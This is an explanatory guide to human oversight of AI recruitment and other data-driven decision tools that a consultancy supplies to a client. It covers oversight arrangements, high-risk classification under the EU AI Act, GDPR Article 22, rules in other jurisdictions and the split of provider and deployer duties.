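# Human oversight of AI and data-driven systems built for clients or recommended to them

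## What human oversight means when one organisation supplies the system and another uses it

Human oversight means people monitoring an automated system, judging its outputs and stepping in when one is wrong or harmful. It matters most where a system helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a welfare payment, and EU law requires it for many such systems. Often a consultancy, a software firm or an integrator (a company that assembles other firms' components into a working product) designs or recommends the system, and another organisation runs it from day to day.

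For example, a retailer might receive 500 job applications a day and pay a consultancy to build a tool that scores them. The tool gives each applicant a number and a recommendation, "shortlist" or "reject". The consultancy is the supplier and the retailer is the client. These are everyday terms that do not always match the roles defined in law. The overseers are the recruiters whom the retailer assigns to monitor the tool and to correct, reject or stop its outputs. The affected persons are the applicants, who never see the tool and may not know that it exists.

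*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of an AI recruitment tool into five stages. Software first parses the CV and the job description, extracting facts such as dates and job titles from the text. It then turns both documents into vectors, long lists of numbers that represent their content. It scores the applicant by how close the two vectors are, or gets a score directly from a large language model. It ranks the applicants to make a shortlist, and a recruiter makes the final decision. An early mistake can affect every later stage. If the parser misreads a two-column CV and leaves out three years of shop work, the score falls and the recommendation changes to "reject", and the recruiter may see only the recommendation.

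### Monitor, evaluate, intervene

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, offers a workable definition. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines human oversight as "the active involvement of at least one human operator" who monitors the system's operation, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. The operator must have proper training and enough authority to override the system. Each element can be missing while others are present. For example, a recruiter who gets a daily chart of rejection rates but no CVs can monitor the system but cannot evaluate its decisions. If she also gets the CVs, she can evaluate the decisions, but she still cannot intervene unless she has a way to hold back a rejection.

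The EDPS also calls oversight "meaningful" when the person's involvement improves the decisions and is more than a formality, which supposes that someone has put her in a position to examine the substance. Oversight is "effective" when it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, by preventing or reducing harm or by making decisions fairer and more reliable. The two overlap, since both include better decisions. In practice, meaningful oversight depends largely on the overseer's time, information and authority, which the retailer can examine before the tool goes live. Judging effectiveness requires data from actual use, because overseers miss many errors even when they appear to have all three.

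In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether it makes harms less likely and less severe, and they describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. In a handover, a recruiter using a screening tool takes over where the tool cannot cope, say with a CV that it cannot read. In error detection, she notices that a confident "reject" is wrong. In synergy, she corrects the tool's mistakes and leaves its good recommendations alone, so that together they choose better than either would separately. A client that asks its supplier for "effective oversight" may mean any of these, and they require quite different interfaces, staffing and tests.

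### Four arrangements

People can stand in several positions relative to a system's output, and the phrase "a human checks it" covers all of them.

| Arrangement | At the retailer | If the recruiter does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides with the system's advice | The recruiter reads the application and the tool's recommendation, then chooses | Nobody decides |
| A person approves each output | The tool drafts a rejection, and the recruiter must confirm it | The rejection stays in the queue |
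| A person monitors and intervenes | Rejections go out at six o'clock unless the recruiter stops them | The rejection goes out |
| A person reviews afterwards | The recruiter reads a sample of last week's rejections | The rejection has already gone out |

The last column uses the distinction in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) between people who help make a decision and people who correct it. A person has a constitutive role if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution. Baum and Laux compare this person to a gate and reserve the term "human in the loop" for this role. A person has a corrective role if the process runs by itself but they can prevent, change or override the result. Baum and Laux compare this person to a switch and use the term "human on the loop".

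An older and influential scale of automation levels does not mark this break. It places a computer that acts once a person approves just one step below a computer that gives the person a limited time to veto. For the retailer, the step could be a single setting in the software and might look like a small gain in efficiency. But if two recruiters are ill one day, applications pile up under mandatory approval, whereas under the veto window every rejection goes out without anyone having read it.

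Which arrangement is in place depends on whether the reviewer can act before an applicant is affected, not on how much time has passed. If the retailer holds all rejections until a Friday review, the reviewer can still act in time, so Baum and Laux class this as real-time monitoring with a delay. Once the emails have gone, the reviewer can change only how the tool treats later applicants, for instance by moving the cut-off score or asking for retraining. The EDPS accepts reviewing a sample of decisions afterwards when there are too many cases to check each one, but warns that the harm may be done before anyone finds it. With a 5% sample, the recruiter reads 25 of the day's 500 applications, and an error among the other 475 may never be found. The EDPS therefore recommends samples that represent different groups of people, with closer scrutiny where risk is high or the system's confidence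 is low. People can also set limits in advance on what the tool may do alone. Baum and Laux count this as a corrective role as long as somebody revises the limits in light of how the tool behaves.

Baum and Laux say that approving each output does not by itself make a person an overseer. In their account, oversight is always corrective and requires someone who is systematically prepared to monitor and intervene. A recruiter who must click "confirm" 500 times and does so without thinking is in the loop but is not overseeing the system. The EDPS's looser wording would count her as an overseer if she really evaluated each case. Baum and Laux are proposing a vocabulary and defend it on conceptual grounds, so no experiment could decide the matter. On either account, a log full of approvals is not evidence of oversight. One recruiter who handled all 500 applications in a seven-and-a-half-hour day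 would have 54 seconds for each, without a break. At five minutes each, they would take nearly 42 hours, or a full day's work for between five and six recruiters. The supplier and the client should do this sum before they choose an arrangement.

A system that is meant only to advise can also end up making the decisions. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, a police force in northern England, deployed a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers kept the final decision, but the EDPS reports that they frequently followed the rating. The EDPS recommends that where people rely heavily on a system's suggestions, the organisation should presume the system is automated and oversee it accordingly. If the retailer's recruiters open only the applications marked "shortlist", they decide about those with the tool's advice, but the tool alone decides about the rest. The applicants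 with most to lose then have the weaker oversight, so it is safer to name the oversight arrangement separately for each kind of output.

The same recruiter may also hold both roles. She uses the recommendations in her work, and her employer expects her to notice when they are wrong. Baum and Laux do not forbid this, but they point out that someone who works inside a process loses critical distance from it. One of their remedies is to place a more independent overseer at another level.

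Gaube and colleagues build such levels into their framework, and their worked example is close to the retailer's case. An AI system transcribes recorded job interviews and gives each applicant a fit score from 0 to 100. Poor audio makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, which can lower their scores. A hiring manager who sees a warning about one recording can ignore the score and assess that applicant herself, but she cannot easily see that a whole group scores lower. Spotting that pattern requires a technician who watches aggregate results, and a compliance officer then assesses whether it is a fairness problem. The example is an illustration and includes no field results, but writing it out exposed the risk that two people formally designated as overseers might each leave the job to the other.

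### Systems that are not AI

All of this applies whether or not the retailer's tool is AI. A data-driven system is any system that turns data into scores, recommendations or decisions, using either a model that learned from examples or rules that somebody wrote. The EDPS deliberately covers both. Its examples of harm include Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019 and caused widespread injustice. The scheme compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with tax records, and a discrepancy often led to a debt notice. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but managers set targets that rewarded volume, and many employees processed them without a proper review.

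AI law is narrower. Under Article 3 of the EU's AI Act, an AI system "infers" from its input how to generate outputs, and a recital (an explanatory passage in the preamble) excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons". Privacy World's *Understanding the Scope of Artificial Intelligence (AI) System Definition* (2025), a law-firm commentary, lists typical exclusions: spreadsheets and dashboards that carry out fixed calculations, classical chess programs, and forecasts from simple averages. But written rules do not always exclude a system. According to the European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), an expert system that reasons from knowledge encoded by specialists, such as an early medical diagnosis program, can count as AI.

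Credit scoring shows how awkward the boundary is. Poretschkin and Naeven (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, give a scorecard of the sort that lenders use. A monthly income between 3,000 and 5,000 costs the customer 3 points. One payment that was 30 to 59 days late costs 13, and a clean record earns 8. Whether such a card is AI depends on where the points came from, and Poretschkin and Naeven sort the possibilities into levels:

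- At level 0, people fix the entire calculation.
- At level 1, people fix its form and data supply the numbers, as in logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome.
- At level 2, data select among structures that people specified beforehand.
- At level 3, data build the structure, as when an algorithm grows a decision tree.
- At level 4, data also shape the features that the model works with, as in large language models.

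Level 0 falls outside the AI Act's definition of an AI system, and levels 3 and 4 fit it well. Level 1 is disputed. The Commission's guidelines appear to exclude regression, but Poretschkin and Naeven find the passage confusing and think the opposite reading is arguable.

Neither the customer who is refused a loan nor the retailer's applicants can tell these levels apart. Suppose the human resources manager replaces the learned model with a written rule that gives two points for each year of shop work, subtracts five for any employment gap longer than a year, and rejects anyone who scores below four. The rule will consistently reject large numbers of people who have raised children or recovered from an illness. The overseer can at least read a written rule, and the EDPS recommends interpretable systems partly for that reason, but she still needs the time to read applications and the authority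 to reverse a rejection. A supplier who establishes that a tool is not legally AI therefore knows more about which statute applies (data protection law still may), but very little more about whether people need to watch the tool.

### Who knows what

Developers and recruiters can discuss a tool directly when their organisation builds it for its own use, but they are separated when a consultancy delivers it to a client. The consultancy knows what data it trained the model on, what the score measures and which kinds of CV the parser handles badly. The retailer knows what the job demands, who applies in which season, how long a recruiter has for each file and what her manager will say if she overrides the tool forty times in a week. The retailer also employs the overseers, so it controls their training, targets and authority.

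Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, find this split throughout the market for hiring tools. Vendors design the algorithms but cannot see the settings in which clients use them. Employers choose and configure the tools but cannot inspect the algorithms, and often receive only a high-level summary. A CV parser may show no bias when its maker tests it alone, yet contribute to discrimination once an employer combines it with a particular ranking method and cut-off score. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue, from a literature review and a reading of regulations, that even with full cooperation no single party could see enough to audit the whole system. This seems too strong for a tool made to order, because a consultancy and a retailer that pooled their access could test the complete system on the retailer's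 own past applications.

The claim is more convincing when the consultancy has built on another company's model. Punzi and colleagues, who worked with developers and compliance staff at a bank, examine recruitment tools that contain a general-purpose language model from a third party. If the third party withholds technical details, the consultancy cannot pass them on, and the retailer's recruiters end up overseeing a tool that the consultancy itself only partly understands.

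The conditions for effective oversight are also split between supplier and client. The EDPS adopts four of them from Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024): the overseer needs a means to intervene, the information to understand and evaluate the system's decisions, the freedom to override them when appropriate, and intentions that fit the role. The supplier largely controls the first two, since it builds the override button and chooses what appears on the screen. The client largely controls the other two through the authority it grants and the targets it sets. Recruiters can do little with a good interface if their manager discourages overrides, or with full authority if the system shows them only an unexplained score.

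The client also needs a way to report problems back to the supplier. Baum and Laux observe that the supplier remains responsible for design and updates throughout the client's cycle of setting up, using and inspecting a system. A recruiter who discovers that the tool marks down career breaks can correct the results only for applicants whose files she opens. The retailer may be able to change the cut-off score, but the consultancy will usually have to change how the model treats career breaks. Unless someone there has agreed to receive her finding and act on it, she will have to keep overriding the same mistake.

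## When the law requires human oversight

Two EU laws can require the retailer to have people oversee its ranking tool. The AI Act's requirement depends on the tool's purpose. Ranking job applicants is a high-risk use, and high-risk systems must have human oversight. This duty starts for recruitment tools on 2 December 2027. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies. Its rule depends on how the retailer reaches each decision, and it doesn't cover a decision if a recruiter really considers the application.

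### Two routes to high-risk status

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover the two ways a system can become high-risk under Article 6 of the AI Act. One is based on product safety and applies to AI that is a product, or a safety component of a product, under the EU legislation listed in Annex I, such as the rules on lifts, toys and medical devices. A system is high-risk by this route only if that legislation also requires an outside body to assess the product.

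The other route is a list, Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The list names particular uses within each area, and an unlisted use is not high-risk by this route, however harmful it might be. For example, the list includes tools that score the creditworthiness of individuals but not tools that score only companies, even if the owner personally guarantees the loan.

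The retailer's tool falls under Annex III, which lists systems for recruiting or selecting people, in particular those that target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. The European Commission gives a nearly identical example, in which a tool compares CVs with a job description and gives recruiters a score, a "top 5" or a label such as "low fit". The recruiters can override these, but the Commission still classes the tool as high-risk because its scores are a primary input to the decision.

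The provider must determine the tool's risk class before delivery, based on its intended purpose. That purpose depends on the sales material as well as the contract. Suppose the consultancy also sells a general document-ranking assistant. The terms of service forbid its use in recruitment, but the brochure shows a recruiter sorting CVs. In the European Commission's view, the exclusion does not keep the assistant out of the high-risk class if the overall presentation promotes the excluded use. A product that its maker advertises for almost any task is also high-risk unless the maker consistently rules out the high-risk uses.

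The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption against providers of general-purpose systems, many of whom advertise uses in human resources, and warns that it may be hard to overcome. A consultancy should find this easier, since it writes its own proposals and can make them consistent with its contracts. If the retailer buys a properly limited tool and ranks applicants with it anyway, it may take on the provider's duties under Article 25.

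### Four exceptions, and the rule on profiling

A system on the Annex III list can still escape the high-risk class. The wording in the European Commission's *Article 6* exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The provider must show that at least one of four conditions holds:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task. Software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for can qualify. Software that labels documents "useful" or "less useful" cannot, because the label is a value judgement.
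- The system improves the result of work that a person has already completed. A recruiter decides and writes down her reasons, and the software then flags a contradiction in them. If the software proposes a substantially different decision, the exception fails.
- The system detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them. It may flag an odd decision, but it must not replace or influence the finished assessment unless a person properly reviews the case.
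- The system performs a preparatory task, such as finding the legal provisions that an official will need. A recommendation on the individual case goes beyond preparation.

The European Commission wants all four exceptions read narrowly because they depart from rules that protect fundamental rights. Only the pattern-detection exception makes human review a condition. The reviewer must reassess what the first decision-maker considered and also examine the software's findings.

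None of the exceptions applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling, which the AI Act defines by reference to the GDPR, is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, health or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling if nobody uses it to draw conclusions about them. The retailer's tool does profile applicants, because it uses personal data from their CVs to predict how well they would suit the job. The consultancy therefore cannot rely on any exception, however small a part the tool plays in the final choice.

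The profiling rule can also apply to software that monitors the overseers. The Commission describes a system that evaluates recruiters' personal characteristics while checking their hiring decisions for departures from company policy. This system cannot be exempt because it profiles the recruiters. A client that buys AI to evaluate its overseers may therefore acquire a second high-risk system.

A provider that relies on an exception must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market and register the system in a public EU database. The document must describe the intended purpose, explain why the system is on the list, identify the exception and show that no profiling takes place. The exception removes the high-risk duties of both provider and deployer, including human oversight, so a client whose supplier claims one should look up the system in the database and ask for the document.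 Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, can re-examine the claim and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

### Adding a person does not change the class

According to the European Commission, a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class simply by adding a mandatory approval step. A recruiter's approval does not change what a recruitment tool is for, and human oversight is a duty that follows from the classification. Human involvement can, however, help to show that a task is only procedural or preparatory.

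The wording of Article 6(3) leaves room to argue that the tool does not materially influence the outcome if a recruiter reads all 500 applications and records her own view before she sees any score. However, the provider has to classify the tool before anyone uses it, and it cannot promise that recruiters with 54 seconds per application will work like that. Exempting a tool because a person is present would also remove the duty to make that person's oversight effective. The Commission gives the example of a background-checking tool that labels applicants "low", "medium" or "high risk". Although human review is formally part of the process, an employer may drop the "high risk" applicants before anyone reads their files. Tools that profile people cannot use the exemption in any case.

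The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. They are also still a draft. The consultation closed in July 2026, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, a law-firm note of 20 November 2026, reports that the Commission had not yet adopted a final version. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a software vendor's blog, says the Commission plans to do so by the end of the year. It also expects enforcement authorities to start from the Commission's interpretation, so a provider that departs from it needs to document its reasons.

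### Linked components

Some of the components in a recruitment tool would be exempt if they stood alone. The European Commission looks at the whole. If the joint output of several components materially influences a decision about a person, they count as one high-risk system, and this extends to AI agents that act in linked steps. A component stays eligible for an exemption only if it is truly separable and does not feed the outputs that influence the decision. Applied to the retailer, this gives:

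| Component | On its own | Beside or inside the ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Parser that turns CVs into a searchable database | Exempt | High-risk if its output feeds the score |
| Scheduler that books interviews | Exempt | Still exempt if it plays no part in selection |
| Audit of past hiring decisions, using anonymised data | Exempt | Still exempt if it stays out of live applications |
| Scoring and ranking | High-risk | High-risk |

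The parser doesn't evaluate applicants, but its mistakes can lower their scores, which explains its entry in the table. The Commission's draft is inconsistent about a CV organiser, which it describes as performing a "narrow procedural task" while citing the exception for preparatory tasks. The organiser is exempt under either exception, as long as recruiters only search the database. A consultancy that later connects the database to a scoring model should classify the combined system again.

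### What applies now, and what applies later

The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026. The EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is high-risk by the product route.

The delay was partly because the European standards bodies had missed their deadlines. A harmonised standard is a technical standard written at the Commission's request and published in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the matching legal requirement. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), as updated in October 2026, lists one finished standard for AI systems, on quality management, and describes the rest as still in development. Providers therefore have no harmonised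 standard for human oversight yet. Legal 500 points out that the new dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready, and advises companies not to plan on another extension.

The high-risk rules will apply to a tool that goes into service before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. However, systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. The European Commission's draft still gives the older cut-off of 2 August 2026. Launching early may gain the retailer little, because a ranking tool rarely keeps the same design for long.

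Other parts of the AI Act already bind the consultancy and the retailer, but none of them requires anyone to oversee the ranking tool:

- Some practices are unlawful whoever supervises them. Since February 2025, for example, nobody may use AI to infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. Two further bans, on AI-generated intimate imagery without consent and on child sexual abuse material, have applied since 2 December 2026, as William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) reports.
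- Providers and deployers must support the AI literacy of their staff, meaning the knowledge that people need to use AI in an informed way. The old text required them to ensure a sufficient level "to their best extent". The new text, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets beside it, does not oblige them to guarantee any particular level.
- Since 2 August 2026, people must know when they are dealing with an AI system. If applicants apply through a chatbot, it must be clear to them that it is one.

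The EU's transparency rules require businesses to disclose AI-generated text that they publish on matters of public interest, but Mondaq's *The EU’s New AI Transparency Rules* notes an exception for text that a human has reviewed. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026), a commentary on the Commission's final guidelines for these rules, finds that several of the tests depend on whether someone exercised real control. The exception covers published text, so it does not apply to a tool that ranks applicants.

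### Article 22 of the GDPR

Until December 2027, the main EU rule on human involvement in the retailer's decisions is Article 22 of the GDPR. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A rejected job application can qualify, and the GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the result.

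Much then depends on the word "solely". In guidelines finalised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that a token gesture does not count as human involvement. They expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. A recruiter who reads the application and the recommendation before choosing will normally meet that standard. The standard is not met if the recruiter confirms the recommendation without thinking, if the period for vetoing it ends before anyone has opened the files, or if the review takes place after the rejections have gone out. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice held that a score produced at an earlier step may itself be the decision if its recipient draws strongly on it.

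Human involvement takes a decision out of Article 22 of the GDPR, whereas the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and its Article 14 requires that oversight to be effective. A recruiter might spend five minutes on every application, weigh each recommendation honestly and still miss most of the tool's mistakes. Her decisions would probably no longer be "solely" automated, but the retailer would struggle to call her oversight effective. Conversely, if applicants explicitly consented to automated rejection and could ask for a human to intervene, the retailer might satisfy Article 22 and still lack the continuing oversight that the AI Act will require.

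The two laws also differ in what they regulate. Article 22 concerns individual decisions, so it may cover the rejections that nobody reads but not the shortlist that a recruiter discusses with her manager. The AI Act classifies the system as a whole, and its oversight duty covers both groups of applicants.

### Other jurisdictions

Some laws outside the EU resemble Article 22 in that their special rules don't apply to decisions with enough human involvement. Others base their requirements on how much is at stake, as the AI Act does.

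In February 2026, the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", and an organisation assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. The Act allows significant automated decisions on wider grounds than EU law does, but sets tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must also inform people about these decisions, hear their representations, and let them obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The retailer could therefore automate rejections more freely in Britain than in France, as long as someone was available to reconsider them.

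California gives the most usable definition of human oversight. Its privacy regulator's rules on automated decision-making technology took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions, including hiring, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To fall outside them, a business needs a person who knows how to interpret the output, reviews and analyses it alongside other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who sees only a score does not meet this standard, because she has no other information to review. The rules apply only to businesses that California's privacy statute covers, which leaves out many small ones.

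Colorado's 2024 AI law has a different trigger. As enacted, it covers systems that make a consequential decision, such as one about a job or a loan, or that are a substantial factor in making it. A person who receives an adverse decision must have a chance to appeal, with human review if technically feasible. The retailer's tool would still be covered despite the recruiter's involvement if the score carried substantial weight. In 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start to 30 June 2026, while proposals to rewrite it continued. Suppliers should therefore check the current statute before relying on a description of the 2024 text.

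Two further instruments bind governments, so they matter to a consultancy with government clients. Memorandum M-25-21, which the US Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Federal agencies must arrange human oversight for it and train the people who operate it. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to systems that assist or replace federal officials, and it grades each system from level I to level IV by its likely impact. A department may let a system at level I or II decide without direct human involvement, while a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV. Tying oversight to the impact level makes the Canadian rule easy to apply, but the person making the final decision may still not consider it carefully.

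### Where no law requires it

A supplier and a client may commit to oversight even where no statute applies. The best-known general standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which describes a management system for organisations that develop or use AI. An organisation that adopts it sets policies, assigns responsibilities, assesses impacts and selects controls, and an outside auditor can certify the result. The certificate covers how the organisation manages AI. It does not show that a particular client's recruiters have enough time to read CVs, and it does not bring the presumption of compliance that comes with the EU's harmonised standards. A retailer that asks for the certificate should also ask which of the supplier's activities it covers.

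Suppliers' own policies can be more specific. Under the human oversight and control goal in Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard of 2022, its teams must identify the people who will oversee a system and design it so that those people can interpret its behaviour, avoid relying on it too much and know when to override it. The standard applies to Microsoft's design work, but the customer still decides how many recruiters to employ and what targets to set them.

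OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit its customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, such as employment, without human review. If the consultancy builds the ranking tool on an OpenAI model, it must meet this condition even in a country that has no AI law. The policies do not specify how long a review must last or what the reviewer must see, so the consultancy and the retailer have to agree on both.

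## Who owes the duty: supplier, client or both

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must build it so that people can oversee it, and the deployer must assign people to do so. A retailer that orders a ranking tool from a consultancy may be both provider and deployer, even though the consultancy wrote all the code. The retailer will probably expect to be only the deployer.

Article 3(3) of the EU AI Act defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market or puts it into service under their own name or trademark. According to CDBF's *Who is a provider within the meaning of the European AI Regulation*, a Swiss banking-law commentary, putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, and it makes no difference whether anyone pays. A retailer that commissions a tool, puts its own name on it and uses it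 to rank applicants therefore meets the definition.

Under Article 3(4), a deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their authority in a professional activity. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret authority as responsibility for the decision to deploy the system and for how it and its outputs are used. An organisation can have that responsibility without any technical control over the system. Employees who follow the organisation's instructions are not separate deployers, so the retailer owes the deployer's duties and its recruiters do not. The guidelines cover disclosure, for instance of deepfakes, but the same definition of a deployer applies to oversight.

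According to two law-firm notes, Stephenson Harwood's *The roles of the provider and deployer in AI systems and models* (2024) and Mishcon de Reya's *Are you a 'Provider' or 'Deployer' of an AI System* (2024), the roles of provider and deployer depend on the facts. The labels in a contract do not settle them. A clause naming the consultancy as "provider" does not make it one if the retailer has put the tool into service as its own.

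### Five ways to deliver the tool

The provider's main oversight duties are in Articles 13 and 14. It must design measures that let people understand, override and stop the system, and it must explain them in the instructions for use. Under Article 26, the deployer must follow those instructions, assign overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, and tell the provider about risks. Applied to the retailer's high-risk tool, this gives:

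| Arrangement | Provider | Deployer | The consultancy's oversight tasks | The retailer's oversight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Vendor of the recommended tool | Retailer | None under the Act; careful advice under its contract | Overseers, monitoring, reports to the vendor |
| Tool built to order under the retailer's name | Retailer | Retailer | Information and help, under a written agreement | Oversight design, instructions, overseers, monitoring |
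| Product licensed under the consultancy's name | Consultancy | Retailer | Oversight design and instructions | Overseers, monitoring, reports to the consultancy |
| General-purpose model configured for hiring | Whoever turns it into a hiring tool | Retailer | Oversight design and instructions, if it is the provider | Overseers and monitoring, plus the design if it is the provider |
| Managed service with the consultancy's reviewers | Usually the consultancy | Usually the retailer | Oversight design, instructions and, by contract, the reviewers | Monitoring, and making sure that the reviewers have competence and authority |

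### Advice only

Suppose the retailer asks the consultancy which ranking tool to buy and how to supervise it. The consultancy compares several products, recommends one and leaves. The AI Act regulates "operators", a term that covers providers, deployers, product manufacturers, importers, distributors and authorised representatives. An adviser is none of these. If the retailer's staff cannot realistically oversee the recommended tool, the retailer or the vendor may be in breach of the Act, but the consultancy is not.

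The consultancy keeps this position only while it does nothing but advise. It may become a distributor if it resells the tool, and a provider if it puts its own logo on the tool. Its advice can also change the client's role. For example, if it tells the retailer to rank applicants with an ordinary office chatbot, the retailer may become the provider of a high-risk system without anyone noticing.

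An adviser's legal duties come mainly from its contract and the law of negligence, and they differ between countries. In England, a contract for services includes an implied promise to use reasonable care and skill. The consultancy promises to advise as carefully as a competent consultant would, but not that the tool will work. Few cases show what competence means for AI oversight, so a court would probably rely on expert witnesses and published guidance. French courts go further and expect a professional IT supplier to find out what the client needs and warn the client of a product's limits. American courts have mostly refused to recognise "computer malpractice" as a separate wrong, which makes the written terms more important there.

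English law can also impose a duty in negligence on an adviser who takes responsibility for advice on which the client relies. The scope of that duty depends on the purpose of the advice. In *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton* (2021), the UK Supreme Court asked what risk the adviser's duty was meant to guard against. If the retailer asked only which tool would connect to its payroll software, losses from poor oversight might fall outside the duty. If it asked whether two recruiters could run the tool lawfully, those losses would be much more likely to fall within the duty.

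English courts have held that solicitors should mention a risk to the client that they notice during their work, even when they were hired only for a limited job. It is less certain that the same rule binds technology consultants, but a consultancy that leaves oversight out of its report would be wise to say so in writing and to explain that the retailer still needs advice on it.

The adviser owes these duties to the retailer. It is unlikely to owe any to the applicants, who never see its report and do not rely on it. This is a serious gap, because the applicants bear most of the harm when the tool is wrong. A retailer that rejects a good shop assistant may hire another, never find out about the error and so have no reason to complain about the advice.

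The consultancy's own policy can partly fill the gap. Under such a policy, the consultancy might refuse to recommend a hiring tool unless the client commits enough staff to review the tool's output. Professional codes set similar expectations. For example, the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, asks members in its code of ethics to evaluate computer systems thoroughly, including their possible risks. However, applicants usually cannot enforce a policy or a code, and the retailer can do so only if the contract includes it.

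### What competent advice contains

"Keep a human in the loop" is not advice that the retailer can act on. A competent report on oversight would cover at least the following:

- **The retailer's legal role.** The report should state whether the tool is high-risk, who its provider is, and which later steps, such as adding a logo or using the tool for promotions, could make the retailer the provider.
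- **The evidence that the tool works.** The retailer needs to know who tested it, on whose applications, and what the vendor would not disclose. If nobody has tested it on applications for shop work, the report should say that.
- **A separate arrangement for each kind of output.** The report should also say what happens to an application if nobody acts on it.
- **The staff hours.** At five minutes each, two full-time recruiters can read only 180 of the 500 applications a day. The retailer must then hire more people, use the tool for less or accept a backlog, and it should make that choice before it signs.
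- **Who has authority.** Named people should be able to reverse a result, switch the tool off and report a defect to the vendor.
- **The alternatives.** Closing a vacancy after 200 applications might solve the problem without any tool.
- **The adviser's interests.** If the vendor pays the consultancy a commission, the retailer should know.
- **When the advice expires.** A new model or twice as many applications could make the staffing plan worthless.

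The staff hours are the easiest item to omit, because including them can make the recommended product look much more expensive. If the tool saves the retailer money only when nobody reads the rejections, the adviser should say so plainly. The client may still go ahead, but it can no longer claim that it did not know the cost of oversight.

### A tool built to order

Stephenson Harwood thinks that a client that hires a specialist to build an AI system around the client's own data or algorithms is likely to be the provider, and that the specialist may have no role under the AI Act. The treatment of general-purpose models gives this view some support. The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran reports that, under the Commission's 2025 draft guidelines, a company that develops such a model for a customer is not its provider if the customer places it on the market. That passage was a draft and concerned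 models rather than systems, so it supports the view only by analogy.

If the consultancy delivers the same software under its own trademark, it supplies the system for first use and becomes the provider. Many internal tools carry no brand, and the AI Act does not explain how to treat them. The consultancy and the retailer should agree before work starts which of them is the provider and make the facts match, including the name on the login screen, the instructions for use and the declaration of conformity (the document in which a provider takes responsibility for compliance).

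This rule gives consultancies an incentive to deliver everything under the client's name. The retailer then owes all the provider duties, including the design of oversight, although it hired the consultancy because it could not build such a system itself. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) identifies "a degree of legal fiction" in duties that assume knowledge or control that a user may lack. That comment concerns users who become providers in other ways, but it also applies to the retailer.

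Article 25(4) reduces the problem by requiring a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply. This is the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which includes the changes of July 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88*, a copy of the matching passage in the preamble, mentions model training, testing and integration into software.

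The duty probably covers a consultancy that builds the entire tool, because the consultancy clearly supplies training, testing and integration. The wording is a slightly awkward fit, since nobody "integrates" a complete system into itself. For oversight, the agreement should give the retailer the test results, the kinds of CV that the parser misreads, an explanation of what the score measures and a copy of the tool for trying difficult cases. It should also require the consultancy to change the screen if recruiters cannot understand it.

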